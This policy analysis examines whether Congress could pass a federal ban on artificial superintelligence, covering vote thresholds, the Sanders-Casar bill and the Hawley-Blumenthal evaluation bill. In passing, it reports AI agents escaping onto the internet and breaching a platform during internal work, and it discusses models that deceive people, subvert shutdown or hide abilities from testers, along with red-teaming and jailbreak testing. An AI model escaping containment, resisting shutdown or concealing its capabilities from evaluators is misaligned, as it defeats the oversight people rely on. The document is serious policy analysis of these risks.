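# Prospects for a Superintelligence Ban in the US Congress

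## What a federal ban would be and how a bill becomes law

Artificial superintelligence is AI that would exceed human cognitive ability across most fields. A federal ban would be an act of Congress that forbids anyone in the United States to build or release such a system, with no end date. A bill to do this, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, has been before Congress since September 2026. The Democratic Party won majorities in both the House of Representatives and the Senate in the elections of 3 November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. Donald Trump, a Republican, remains president until January 2029 and can veto bills that Congress passes.

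Part of the pressure for restrictions comes from inside the industry. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said in 2025 that he saw a 1 in 4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the AP that the companies' pursuit of superintelligence was like Russian roulette. In a September poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Trump regards the industry as critical to global competition and the American stock market, and has bristled at anything that might hinder it.

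### How a ban differs from other restrictions

A ban on superintelligence would cover a narrow set of AI systems and have no end date. The chatbots and coding tools on sale in 2026 would stay legal as long as they fell below the law's threshold. Systems above it would be illegal regardless of safety tests or company promises, unless Congress amended or repealed the law. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has proposed a permanent ban of this kind.

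The awkward part of drafting a ban is defining superintelligence, which nobody has yet shown to exist. A definition based on ability comes closest to what people fear, but a developer may find out only after training a model that it meets the definition. Drafters can instead use a compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations in training (10^25, for instance) above which the law applies. Inspectors can check that figure before training starts, but it is a poor measure of ability because better methods produce more capable models with the same amount of computing.

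A pause is a temporary halt to training or releasing advanced AI until a stated condition is met. It is shorter than a ban but can easily cover more AI systems. In early December, a new advocacy group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all development of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that the halt would give Congress time to write good legislation. It would stop every leading company's next model, even if that model came nowhere near superintelligence. If no developer could ever meet the condition for ending a pause, the pause would work as a ban.

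Under an evaluation mandate, a company may build any system but may release it only after it has gone through a government testing programme. Several proposals now circulating in Congress are milder. They would require, for example, incident reporting or continuous independent evaluation of frontier models. An audit can embarrass a company or alert a regulator, but it does not keep a model off the market unless the law also makes release depend on the result.

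Under a power to suspend models, companies build and release freely, but an official may order a halt when something looks dangerous. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked for government authority to stop the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Some lawmakers also want to require companies to keep a "kill switch" so they can stop their own systems after a breach. The effect of a suspension power depends on the official who holds it, and an administration that dislikes limits on AI could choose never to use it. A ban also relies on the executive branch for enforcement, but it leaves officials no discretion over whether the system is legal.

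Limits on inputs restrict what goes into a model, chiefly advanced chips and the data centres that house them, rather than the model itself. Existing examples mostly concern China. A revised version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, a House bill, would permanently forbid selling the most advanced chips to Chinese buyers or giving them remote access to those chips. This is not a ban in the sense used here, because an American company could still build superintelligence without breaking the law. Chips are easier to trace than software because they are physical goods, but enforcement has been mixed. Lau and colleagues describe allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, helped to supply restricted chips to China. They also describe a rule of 16 November 2026 addressing a loophole that let Chinese developers rent computing power on such chips in data centres abroad.

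One bill can combine several of these measures. It can also override state law on the same subject, which lawyers call pre-emption. Members of Congress have not agreed on whether federal AI rules should do so.

### From introduction to law

Suppose that in February 2027 a member of the House introduces a bill with one operative sentence: no person may develop or release artificial superintelligence in the United States. A single member can introduce a bill without a vote. According to the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), only bills and joint resolutions can become law. Simple and concurrent resolutions express an opinion or settle internal business, so a simple House resolution that nobody should build superintelligence would not ban it.

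The Speaker, who presides over the House, then refers the bill to every committee with jurisdiction over some part of it, on the advice of the parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official. One of these committees takes the lead. A bare prohibition on companies might go to Energy and Commerce, which has the broadest jurisdiction of any House committee that writes policy, according to a May 2026 guide for congressional staff from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with AI risks. A clause on chip exports would probably bring in Foreign Affairs. The Senate usually sends a bill only to the committee that covers its main subject.

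Most bills never get out of committee. A committee receives far more bills than it can work on, and its chair, who always belongs to the majority party, chooses which ones get attention. A chair who favours the ban may hold a hearing, but doesn't have to. The more important step is the markup, a meeting where members vote on amendments and then on whether to report the bill to the full chamber. Reporting takes a majority of the committee, and chairs rarely schedule a markup they expect to lose. If a House chair refuses to act, 218 members can bring the bill to the floor without the committee's consent by signing a discharge petition.

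House leaders have two main ways to bring a bill to the floor. Under "suspension of the rules", the House debates for 40 minutes, allows no floor amendments, and passes the bill if two-thirds of those voting agree. Most bills that reach the floor are handled this way because most are uncontroversial. A ban would more likely come up under a special rule, a resolution that sets the terms of debate for one bill. The Rules Committee, which has nine members from the majority party and four from the minority, writes the rule. The House adopts the rule, debates the bill, considers a final minority motion to send it back to committee, and votes on passage. The bill passes with a simple majority, or 218 votes if all 435 members vote.

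The Senate has no equivalent of the special rule. A simple majority cannot end debate on a bill, so opponents can filibuster, holding the bill up by refusing to let debate end. Senators can overcome a filibuster through cloture, a vote to limit debate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*, sixteen senators must sign the motion, the Senate usually votes on it on the second day of session afterwards, and it passes with three-fifths of all senators, normally 60. Because the threshold is a share of all senators, not only those present, a supporter's absence has the same effect as a no vote. Senators can filibuster most bills at least twice, first on the motion to take up the bill and then on the bill itself.

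A bill needs only a simple majority for final passage in the Senate, and the vice president breaks a tie. But a bill with 56 supporters and 44 opponents would fall four votes short of the 60 needed for cloture, so the Senate would never hold the final vote. Budget reconciliation avoids cloture, but it is a procedure for tax and spending measures, so it would not cover a plain prohibition.

The two chambers must then agree on identical text. They can send amendments back and forth, or appoint members to a conference committee that negotiates a compromise, which both chambers have to approve. Senators can filibuster the compromise too.

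Once Congress has settled the text, the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act. The bill becomes law if he signs it, or if he does nothing while Congress is in session. If he does nothing and Congress has adjourned, the bill fails, which is called a pocket veto. Congress can override a regular veto with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Successful overrides are rare, so Congress typically has to accommodate the president's position while it is still writing the bill, according to the Congressional Research Service.

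### The seats after the midterms

Democrats will have 260 seats in the new House and Republicans 173, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democrat Jake Johnson wins Minnesota U.S. House district following recount* (2026) and CBS News' projection in *After recount, Democrat Jake Johnson flips Minnesota House seat in major upset*. Two Louisiana seats remain open until runoffs on 12 December. Johnson, the 260th Democrat, won by 317 votes out of about 325,000, and Minnesota's canvassing board is due to certify his result on 8 December. Counts from November give the party 259 seats. A 260-seat majority is the Democrats' largest in the House since 1990, and their leaders could lose 42 Democratic votes and still pass a bill without Republican help.

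Democrats will have a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate. They took nine Republican seats, a midterm gain the party last matched in 1958, according to KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026). The 56 include two independents who sit with the Democrats, according to Xinhua's *Chuck Schumer re-elected as Senate Democratic leader in closed-door meeting* (2026). Sanders is one of them.

The table compares these numbers with the thresholds, assuming that every member votes and that all Democrats and the two independents vote in favour.

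| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes from January 2027 | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| House passage | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| Cloture in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Senate passage | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| House override of a veto | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Senate override of a veto | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Stevenson reaches the same figures in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, except that he counted 259 House Democrats and so needed 31 Republicans there. The last column is a minimum, because each Democrat who votes no adds one to the number of Republicans required, and several of the new Democratic senators come from states that usually vote Republican. However, a bill that can get the 60 Senate votes to end a filibuster may also be able to get the 67 needed to override a veto. Sarah Binder, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution who studies the filibuster, told Stevenson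 that a bill moderate enough to win four Republican senators might attract a dozen or more, because so few senators are near the ideological centre. A dozen Republicans and a united Democratic caucus would make 68 votes. Binder was talking about legislation in general, and Democrats would have to move some way from their starting position to win those votes.

The 60-vote threshold is easier to change than the two-thirds vote needed to override a veto, because the Senate set the threshold in its own rules. Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' Senate leader, has said that his caucus will discuss whether to abolish or reform the filibuster, according to The Korea Times' *Schumer defeats leftist challenge to lead US Senate Democrats* (2026). The two-thirds requirement is in the Constitution, so no majority the Democrats have won could change it.

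### What happens on 3 January 2027

Republicans control both chambers and chair every committee until 3 January, when the 120th Congress replaces the 119th. The outgoing Senate has 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats and allied independents, according to *Senate election results* (Skinner, Gooding and Frank, 2026). Schumer then becomes majority leader, while Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democrats' nominee for Speaker, must win a House vote that day. John Thune will lead the Senate minority and Jim Jordan the House minority.

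A bill can become law only during the two-year Congress in which it is introduced. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and every other AI bill of the 119th Congress will therefore lapse on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law by then, even if a committee or one chamber has approved it. A bill's sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but it gets a new number and a new committee referral, and earlier votes no longer count.

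They can also change a bill's wording, and some are already doing so. Lau and colleagues report that Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is reworking her FRONTIER Act, a bill on the most advanced AI models, and may go ahead without Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who co-wrote the original. Her new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems with little human involvement.

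The 120th Congress ends on 3 January 2029, 17 days before the next presidential inauguration, so any ban it passes will go to Trump unless he leaves office early.

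## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, clause by clause

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, forbid AI systems that show certain "precursor" traits, pause work on the largest models, and create a cabinet department with the power to approve new ones. The pause and the precursor clause would affect products and projects that exist now, while the superintelligence ban probably would not.

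### The definition of superintelligence

The sponsors have published two definitions of superintelligence. The first is in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from 3 September, when Sanders and Casar had announced the bill but not yet introduced it. The second is in their press release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted. Both definitions have two branches, one about general ability and one about the power to overthrow human control, and a system that meets either counts as superintelligence.

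| Element | Summary of 3 September | Press release of 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with people | "match or exceed" | "exceeds" |
| Breadth | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" |
| Hidden ability | "can easily be modified to exhibit" | no such phrase |
| Power over humanity | to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity" | to "destroy or disempower humanity" |
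| Power over the government | "overthrowing or undermining" | "overthrowing" |

The later wording is the better guide to the bill. The sponsors gave the Associated Press the text before its release, and the AP's report, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, also describes a system that exceeds human cognitive ability.

Dropping the word "match" from the definition makes the largest difference. The summary of 3 September also covered "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes as AI that could equal human reasoning. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI.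 If Brockman was right, a law with the first definition would have made Astra illegal. Under the second definition, a prosecutor would have to show that Astra beats people in most domains, which a claim of human-level ability does not prove.

Changing "a broad range" to "most" exempts models with uneven abilities. For example, a model might outperform people at programming, mathematics, translation, legal research and weather forecasting but be unable to manage a long project or cope with an unfamiliar situation. Those five fields are arguably a broad range, but they are hardly most of human thought. However, there is no agreed list of cognitive domains, so a developer who treats science as one domain and a regulator who divides it into twenty could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

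Under the phrase about easy modification, the first definition counted a model as superintelligent if a simple change would bring out the ability. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a modest amount of further training can undo those refusals. Without the phrase, a developer could argue that its safeguards keep the model below the line, although a court might answer that a model that refuses to use an ability still has it. The loss of "undermining" matters less. The word might have covered a system that could run an effective propaganda campaign against the government, which is a far lower bar than overthrowing it.

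Neither definition specifies which humans an AI should be compared with. A model may well beat the average adult at chemistry years before it beats the best chemists, so this choice alone could make models illegal years earlier or later.

Casar has also described superintelligence in a way that matches neither text. In an interview clip (Grabien, *Dem Rep. Casar*), he called it AI so powerful that it goes beyond human capabilities "to control it or turn it off". The first branch of the bill's definition depends instead on what the system can do. Casar's description would therefore leave out a system far more intelligent than any person if it always obeyed its operators, although the bill would ban it.

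### The precursor traits

A separate clause covers systems that fall short of superintelligence. The bill, as quoted by Del Schlangen in the libertarian magazine Reason, defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has any of them, and "deploy" includes use inside the company that built it.

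The first trait on the list is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research. Roll Call also names the capacity to bypass restrictions to hack into computers, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions.

Some press accounts have merged this list with the definition of superintelligence. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, for example, lists three kinds of forbidden system: those that surpass human intelligence, those that could overthrow governments, and those with dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands. The confusion probably began with the sponsors, because *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, put all of these systems under a single heading, "Banning AI superintelligence".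 The MeriTalk article also dates the bill's introduction to 3 September, when the sponsors had only announced it.

The bill treats a model that can deceive people as a forbidden system but not a superintelligence, and this distinction probably determines what happens to it. The sponsors want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, and the destruction of superintelligence. A company could presumably retrain and keep a model that turned out to be a skilled hacker, but it would have to delete a superintelligence.

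The precursor clause also restores much of the coverage that the narrower definition removed. A model that only matches human ability no longer counts as a superintelligence, but it is still illegal if it can greatly speed up AI research.

This is the basis of Schlangen's main objection, that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. His best evidence is the sponsors' press release. It claims that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers", a trait the bill lists, and "can automate research to build smarter AI", which is close to the wording of the first trait on the list. He also cites a November estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Schlangen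 accepts that people could argue about whether a doubling is "greatly" accelerating research, but he thinks the word "automate" leaves no room for argument.

The word "automate" is less clear than Schlangen suggests. Automating "the process" of AI research could mean running all of it or any part of it. Ordinary software has handled parts of it for years, such as trying out training settings, so the widest reading would cover tools that nobody considers dangerous. A court would probably choose a narrower reading, and a press release would not bind it. On the narrowest reading, a model would have to do the research from start to finish. But the alternative, "greatly accelerate", still applies. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for most of the gain, then AI alone has raised the pace by more than half, and a prosecutor could reasonably call that a great acceleration. So the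 objection holds for at least some leading models, though less certainly than Schlangen's headline implies.

The sponsors seem to intend part of this. Casar said in the press release that the bill would "immediately halt" certain capabilities, including AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans. He also told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Schlangen points out that the bill uses this term only once and doesn't define it, so it has to rely on the first precursor trait to cover recursive self-improvement.

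The sponsors could reply that a company need only remove the forbidden capability. That may be feasible for knowledge of biological weapons, but it is much harder for AI research, because the ability to speed up research is largely the ability to write software, which many customers pay for.

### The pause on the largest models

The House bill generally defines an advanced AI system as one trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Counting both kinds of arithmetic would prevent a developer from escaping the law by switching number formats. The head of the new department would adjust the threshold every year.

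The pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had established the safety rules the bill requires. Until then, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Its estimate for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, is about 5 × 10^26. That puts GPT-4 at about twice the threshold and Grok 4 at about 50 times. These are outside estimates, and an error by a factor of two would put GPT-4 at the threshold, but no plausible error would bring Grok 4 below it.

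A training run the size of GPT-4's would reach the limit of 10^25 operations halfway through. A run the size of Grok 4's would reach it after 2% of the work, which is two days into a 100-day run at a steady speed.

Suppose Congress passes the same text in 2027, and on the day it becomes law a company has three models of Grok 4's size. One is on sale, one is trained but unreleased, and one is half trained. The half-trained model has already used 2.5 × 10^26 operations, so the company must stop training it. The company cannot release the finished model. It can keep selling the model already on sale, because the pause on deployment covers only unreleased systems, but it cannot change that model.

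That last restriction could have awkward results. If users discovered a way to extract dangerous instructions from the model on sale, the company would usually fix it with more training, which a literal reading of the pause forbids. The same reading would also stop a university from fine-tuning a large open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download). If the model on sale showed a precursor trait, the company could lose that model too, because the precursor clause forbids possession and deployment.

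Small chatbots and most specialised scientific models use far fewer than 10^25 operations and could continue as before. This supports Casar's assurance to reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and fits his stated enthusiasm for the technology's potential "medical breakthroughs". The assurance means less to companies that depend on general-purpose models, because nearly all of their next versions would exceed the threshold.

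The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that generally opposes strict technology regulation, objects that the bill would reduce American innovation. The size of the loss depends mainly on how long the pause lasts, and the bill sets no end date. "Fully staffed" is a hard condition for any federal agency to meet, and this one would have to hire specialists whom AI companies pay very well. Developers could meanwhile keep improving their methods on models below the threshold. That would reduce the economic loss, but it would also reduce the protection, because better methods can make models more capable without pushing them over a compute threshold.

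The sponsors argue that the companies have already accepted the principle of a pause. Senator Bernie Sanders's office cites Anthropic's 2023 commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the technology outpaced its safeguards, and similar promises by Meta and OpenAI last year. The comparison is partly fair, but those promises applied only if a company judged that it could no longer operate a technology safely. The bill would stop every model above the threshold, regardless of what its developer or anyone else had learned about it.

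Administrations often weaken a statute they dislike by leaving posts empty, but under the end condition, empty posts would prolong the pause. A president who wanted development to resume would have to build the department quickly, or get a secretary confirmed who would raise the threshold at the first annual adjustment. How far a secretary could raise it would therefore matter as much as the starting figure.

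### The Department of Artificial Intelligence

Once the pause ended, the department would decide which large models could be released to the public. According to Roll Call, its rules would have to require companies to submit a plan before beginning development and to get final approval before public deployment. The department would also monitor each system for dangerous capabilities throughout its life cycle. A board of AI experts would provide independent scientific and technical advice.

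The first check makes the bill stricter than an evaluation mandate. The early plan matters because a model can do damage before anyone sells it. According to Sanders's office, more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents found a way onto the internet during internal work in July 2026. A check at release would have come too late to stop them.

Casar defends compulsory approval by comparing AI with other products. He told reporters that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry", and he has said that the most advanced AI is less regulated than the average food truck. The comparison supports requiring approval better than it shows how to assess a model. Health inspectors know what a clean kitchen looks like, but evaluators still disagree about how to test a model that may behave differently when tested.

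Much of the law's strength would therefore depend on rules that nobody has written, and on the secretary in charge of them. Until January 2029, that would be someone Trump nominated and the Senate confirmed, with the power to approve the systems that the sponsors fear. The permanent ban would limit that power only for models that met the definition of superintelligence, and the same department would presumably be the first to judge whether they did.

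### Penalties, and whether the law is too vague to enforce

Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. The Associated Press reports that this would apply "in some cases", and The Standard reports that it would cover people who recklessly breach certain provisions. Others could face a 10-year ban from the AI industry. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. Dissolving a large technology company would also shut down product lines that had not broken any rules.

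The sponsors compare the prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, which shows how serious they think the danger is. But unlike someone building a nuclear weapon, an AI developer can create a dangerous capability by accident. A developer may train a model to write better software and discover afterwards that it has also become good at breaking into computers.

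That is why the standard of guilt matters. Schlangen objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, people are generally reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. An executive who reads METR's estimate that AI is speeding up a company's research, and then approves the next model, has at least been warned. Congress could limit the offence to people who knew their system had a forbidden trait. That would protect people who make honest mistakes, but it would also give companies a reason to test less.

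Vagueness is a constitutional problem as well as a practical one. The Fifth Amendment's due process guarantee requires a criminal law to be clear enough for ordinary people to understand what it forbids and for officials to enforce it without being arbitrary. Courts can strike down a criminal law as "void for vagueness" if it fails this test.

The compute threshold is a number, so it would easily survive a vagueness challenge. The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence is the weakest part of the bill. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down as unconstitutionally vague a sentencing clause about crimes that involved a "serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had been imagining a typical version of each crime and then guessing how dangerous it would be. A jury would have to make a similar guess about which abilities "could lead to" a technology that does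 not yet exist.

The list of six traits would help a good deal if prosecutors could charge only those six. A defendant would then know roughly what to avoid, and the jury could look at what an actual model did in tests. The majority in *Johnson* said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct. Some of the six would still be hard to apply. Almost any chatbot can produce a false statement that misleads someone, so "deceive humans" needs a stricter meaning than the everyday one.

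Supporters have a reply, which an open letter on Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* page attributes to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. (Resistbot is a service for writing to members of Congress.) He argues that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. The second point is a reason for Congress to legislate early, but it would not help a prosecutor. Courts do not excuse a vague definition of a crime because the danger is urgent.

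Yampolskiy's first point has support in the case law. Federal law punishes dealing in drugs that are "substantially similar" to banned ones, which is a question for chemists, and in *McFadden v. United States* (2015) the Supreme Court was not persuaded that this was too vague. One reason was that prosecutors had to prove what the defendant knew. The AI bill requires only recklessness, so that reasoning would support it less.

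In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court also considered whether a business can ask the authorities what a rule means before acting. The Department of Artificial Intelligence could answer such questions once it existed, but during the pause it might have no staff, and prison penalties would already apply. Sponsors could fix this by delaying the criminal penalties for precursor traits until the department had published tests for those traits. If they left the text unchanged, a court hearing a challenge would most likely narrow or remove the precursor clause and leave the compute threshold in place.

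### The clause on international agreements

The bill would make it US policy to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world through international agreements, coordination with allies, and measures such as export controls. The new department would work with the State Department to pursue agreements. The clause could not bind other countries, and as a declaration of policy it would not in practice force a reluctant president to conclude a treaty.

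The main dispute is whether the US should act before other countries agree to do the same. The domestic ban and the pause would apply with or without an international agreement. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without one. They worry mainly that Chinese developers could continue while American ones waited.

In response to this objection, Sanders told the Associated Press that Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative", understood that he had to negotiate a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and that the United States and China could do the same now. But the precedent does not support acting first. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to give up weapons together, and neither side stopped building them years in advance in the hope that the other would follow. To address the objection, a sponsor could tie the length of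 the pause to progress in talks with China, though this would let Beijing influence when American companies could resume work.

### Sponsors and status in December 2026

The bill's prominent backers in Congress all caucus with the Democrats. Besides Sanders and Casar, they include Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who helped introduce the House bill. Several employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill in a personal capacity. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher on OpenAI's Safety Systems team, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course.

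House leaders referred H.R. 10538 to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, and S. 5493 went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse on 3 January.

The sponsors said in September that the bill should be a top priority if Democrats won both chambers. Sanders also wanted it raised in the next presidential race. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he said (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). Since the election, Ansari has repeated the demand on X, calling for a pause, regulation of the industry and a ban on superintelligence to be at the "top of the Democratic agenda on day 1".

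Casar's emphasis has shifted to recursive self-improvement (RSI). In early November he posted "Ban RSI", and in an interview released on 11 November he proposed a "skinny bill" on RSI alone, which he thought might even attract Republican support. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed back to the September bill. That bill does not define RSI, so a narrower one would have to.

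## The Senate's 2025 bill on evaluating advanced AI

The prominent backers of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act all caucus with the Democrats, but a Republican wrote an earlier, milder bill on powerful AI models. Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, on 29 September 2025 with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. The bill would let companies release the largest models only if they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy.

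The sponsors publicly justified the bill mostly by pointing to harms that voters already worry about. In his office's press release, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Josh Hawley argued that national security, civil liberties and labour protections must not "take a back seat to AI". Blumenthal complained that companies had rushed unsafe products to market, often without basic testing. A memo on the bill, quoted in Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025), put more weight on catastrophe and listed loss of control and weaponisation by adversaries among the risks the programme would study.

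### Which models and developers the bill covers

U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) applies to AI systems trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, ten times the threshold for the pause in the Sanders bill. Epoch AI's estimates put GPT-4 well below the 10^26 threshold and Grok 4 at about five times that level.

The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it, which normally also needs the president's signature. The secretary alone therefore could not raise the threshold until it covered nothing, or lower it to catch small developers. But the threshold would probably stay at 10^26 even as training methods improved.

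The duties apply to anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for commercial use. They begin when a developer takes steps to start a training run. A company that heavily retrained somebody else's open-weight model could also be covered.

The restriction on release is narrower, because to "deploy" a model means to give someone outside the company access to it, by selling it or publishing it as open source. A company could therefore train a superintelligence and use it in-house without breaking the law, provided it took part in the programme. This is the biggest difference between S. 2938 and a ban. It also matters because the kind of accident that has since alarmed Congress can happen during internal use. OpenAI's agents were doing internal work when they breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code, in July 2026.

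### What the Department of Energy would do

The department would have 90 days to set up the programme, which would measure how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary or terrorist group, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming" (deceiving the people who run the system). It also covers serious erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets, harms that are much harder to test for in a laboratory.

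Testers would use red teams, groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses, and would try jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its restrictions) at least as strong as those expected in the real world. Outside experts would also assess the systems where feasible. Each developer would get a formal report on the risks found in its model.

On request, developers would have to hand over their code, training data, model weights and training details. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the company's permission. Companies would be trusting the government with one of their most valuable assets, and a department holding several companies' weights would be an obvious target for spies. The sponsors may have chosen the Department of Energy partly because its laboratories design nuclear weapons and have long experience keeping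 secrets.

A company that stays out of the programme, withholds requested material or releases a model in breach of these duties faces a fine of at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. The bill sets no maximum fine, but it contains no prison terms and gives the secretary no express power to take a model off the market. A company with a very profitable model could decide to pay, though a court could set the fine far above the minimum.

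The bill is weak on funding and transparency. It provides no new money, as the blog Chemical Facility Security News noted in its *Review* (2025), so the department would have to pay expert testers out of its existing budget. Blumenthal promised that the programme would give the public the information it needs, but the bill requires classified testing and sends the findings to developers and Congress without requiring that any of them be published.

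### Superintelligence, nationalisation and the seven-year limit

The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", all three of these characteristics: it can work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals, match or exceed human performance across most domains or tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. A system that outperformed people at everything but could not modify itself would fall outside the definition. The Sanders bill's definition requires only superior ability or the power to overthrow human control. The phrase about easy modification also appeared in the sponsors' September 2026 summary of the Sanders bill, which suggests that they borrowed it from Hawley's text before dropping it.

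S. 2938 uses this definition only to set a subject for the department's research, and does not outlaw anything that meets it. If superintelligence seems likely to arise, the programme must develop options for "preventing or managing" it, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The bill does not list a prohibition by name, although "preventing" superintelligence is broad enough to include one. Nationalisation and prohibition could have opposite results, because a nationalised project could go on to build superintelligence under government control.

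The secretary must also send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it at least once a year. The plan must recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the programme would have to start by 30 May, and Trump's energy secretary would have to submit the first plan by late February 2028. The programme would expire on 1 March 2034 unless Congress renewed it.

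### How an evaluation mandate could work as a ban

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations while the bill is in force. It joins the programme when it starts the training run and hands over the finished weights when the department asks for them. The testers find that the model can break into hospital networks and sometimes hides its abilities. They send the company a report and recommend ways to contain the model. The company can still release it, because the bill makes release depend on taking part and supplying what the department requests, not on the test results.

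Some early accounts made the bill sound stricter than it is. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described fines for each day that a tool operated "without government clearance", but the bill does not require clearance or approval. MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, written for the advocacy group ARI, is closer to the text in saying that developers must submit systems for testing before deployment. Even that may overstate the requirement, because the programme would "offer" testing and the bill does not state that the tests must finish before a release. Hawley's press release described the duty as submitting product information.

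Congress could turn the mandate into a ban by changing one sentence, so that nobody could release a covered model until the secretary had certified it as safe. What the ban covered would depend mainly on the test for certification. The bill's list of adverse incidents could guide research, but a test based on it would be very hard to pass. For example, loss of control includes any case in which a system "deviates from rules established by human designers", which chatbots do routinely. If certification required that a model pose no risk of such an incident, no model above the threshold would pass, and the law would ban far more than superintelligence. If only models that met the bill's definition of superintelligence failed, most current models would probably pass, and the law would ban the release of superintelligence alone.

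A test can also pass a model that should fail, for instance if the model hides its abilities. Nat Purser, who directs US policy at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, because it is harder to understand why they act as they do. A superintelligence would be just as hard to spot under a ban based on ability, but the developer would not have an official certificate to point to when something went wrong.

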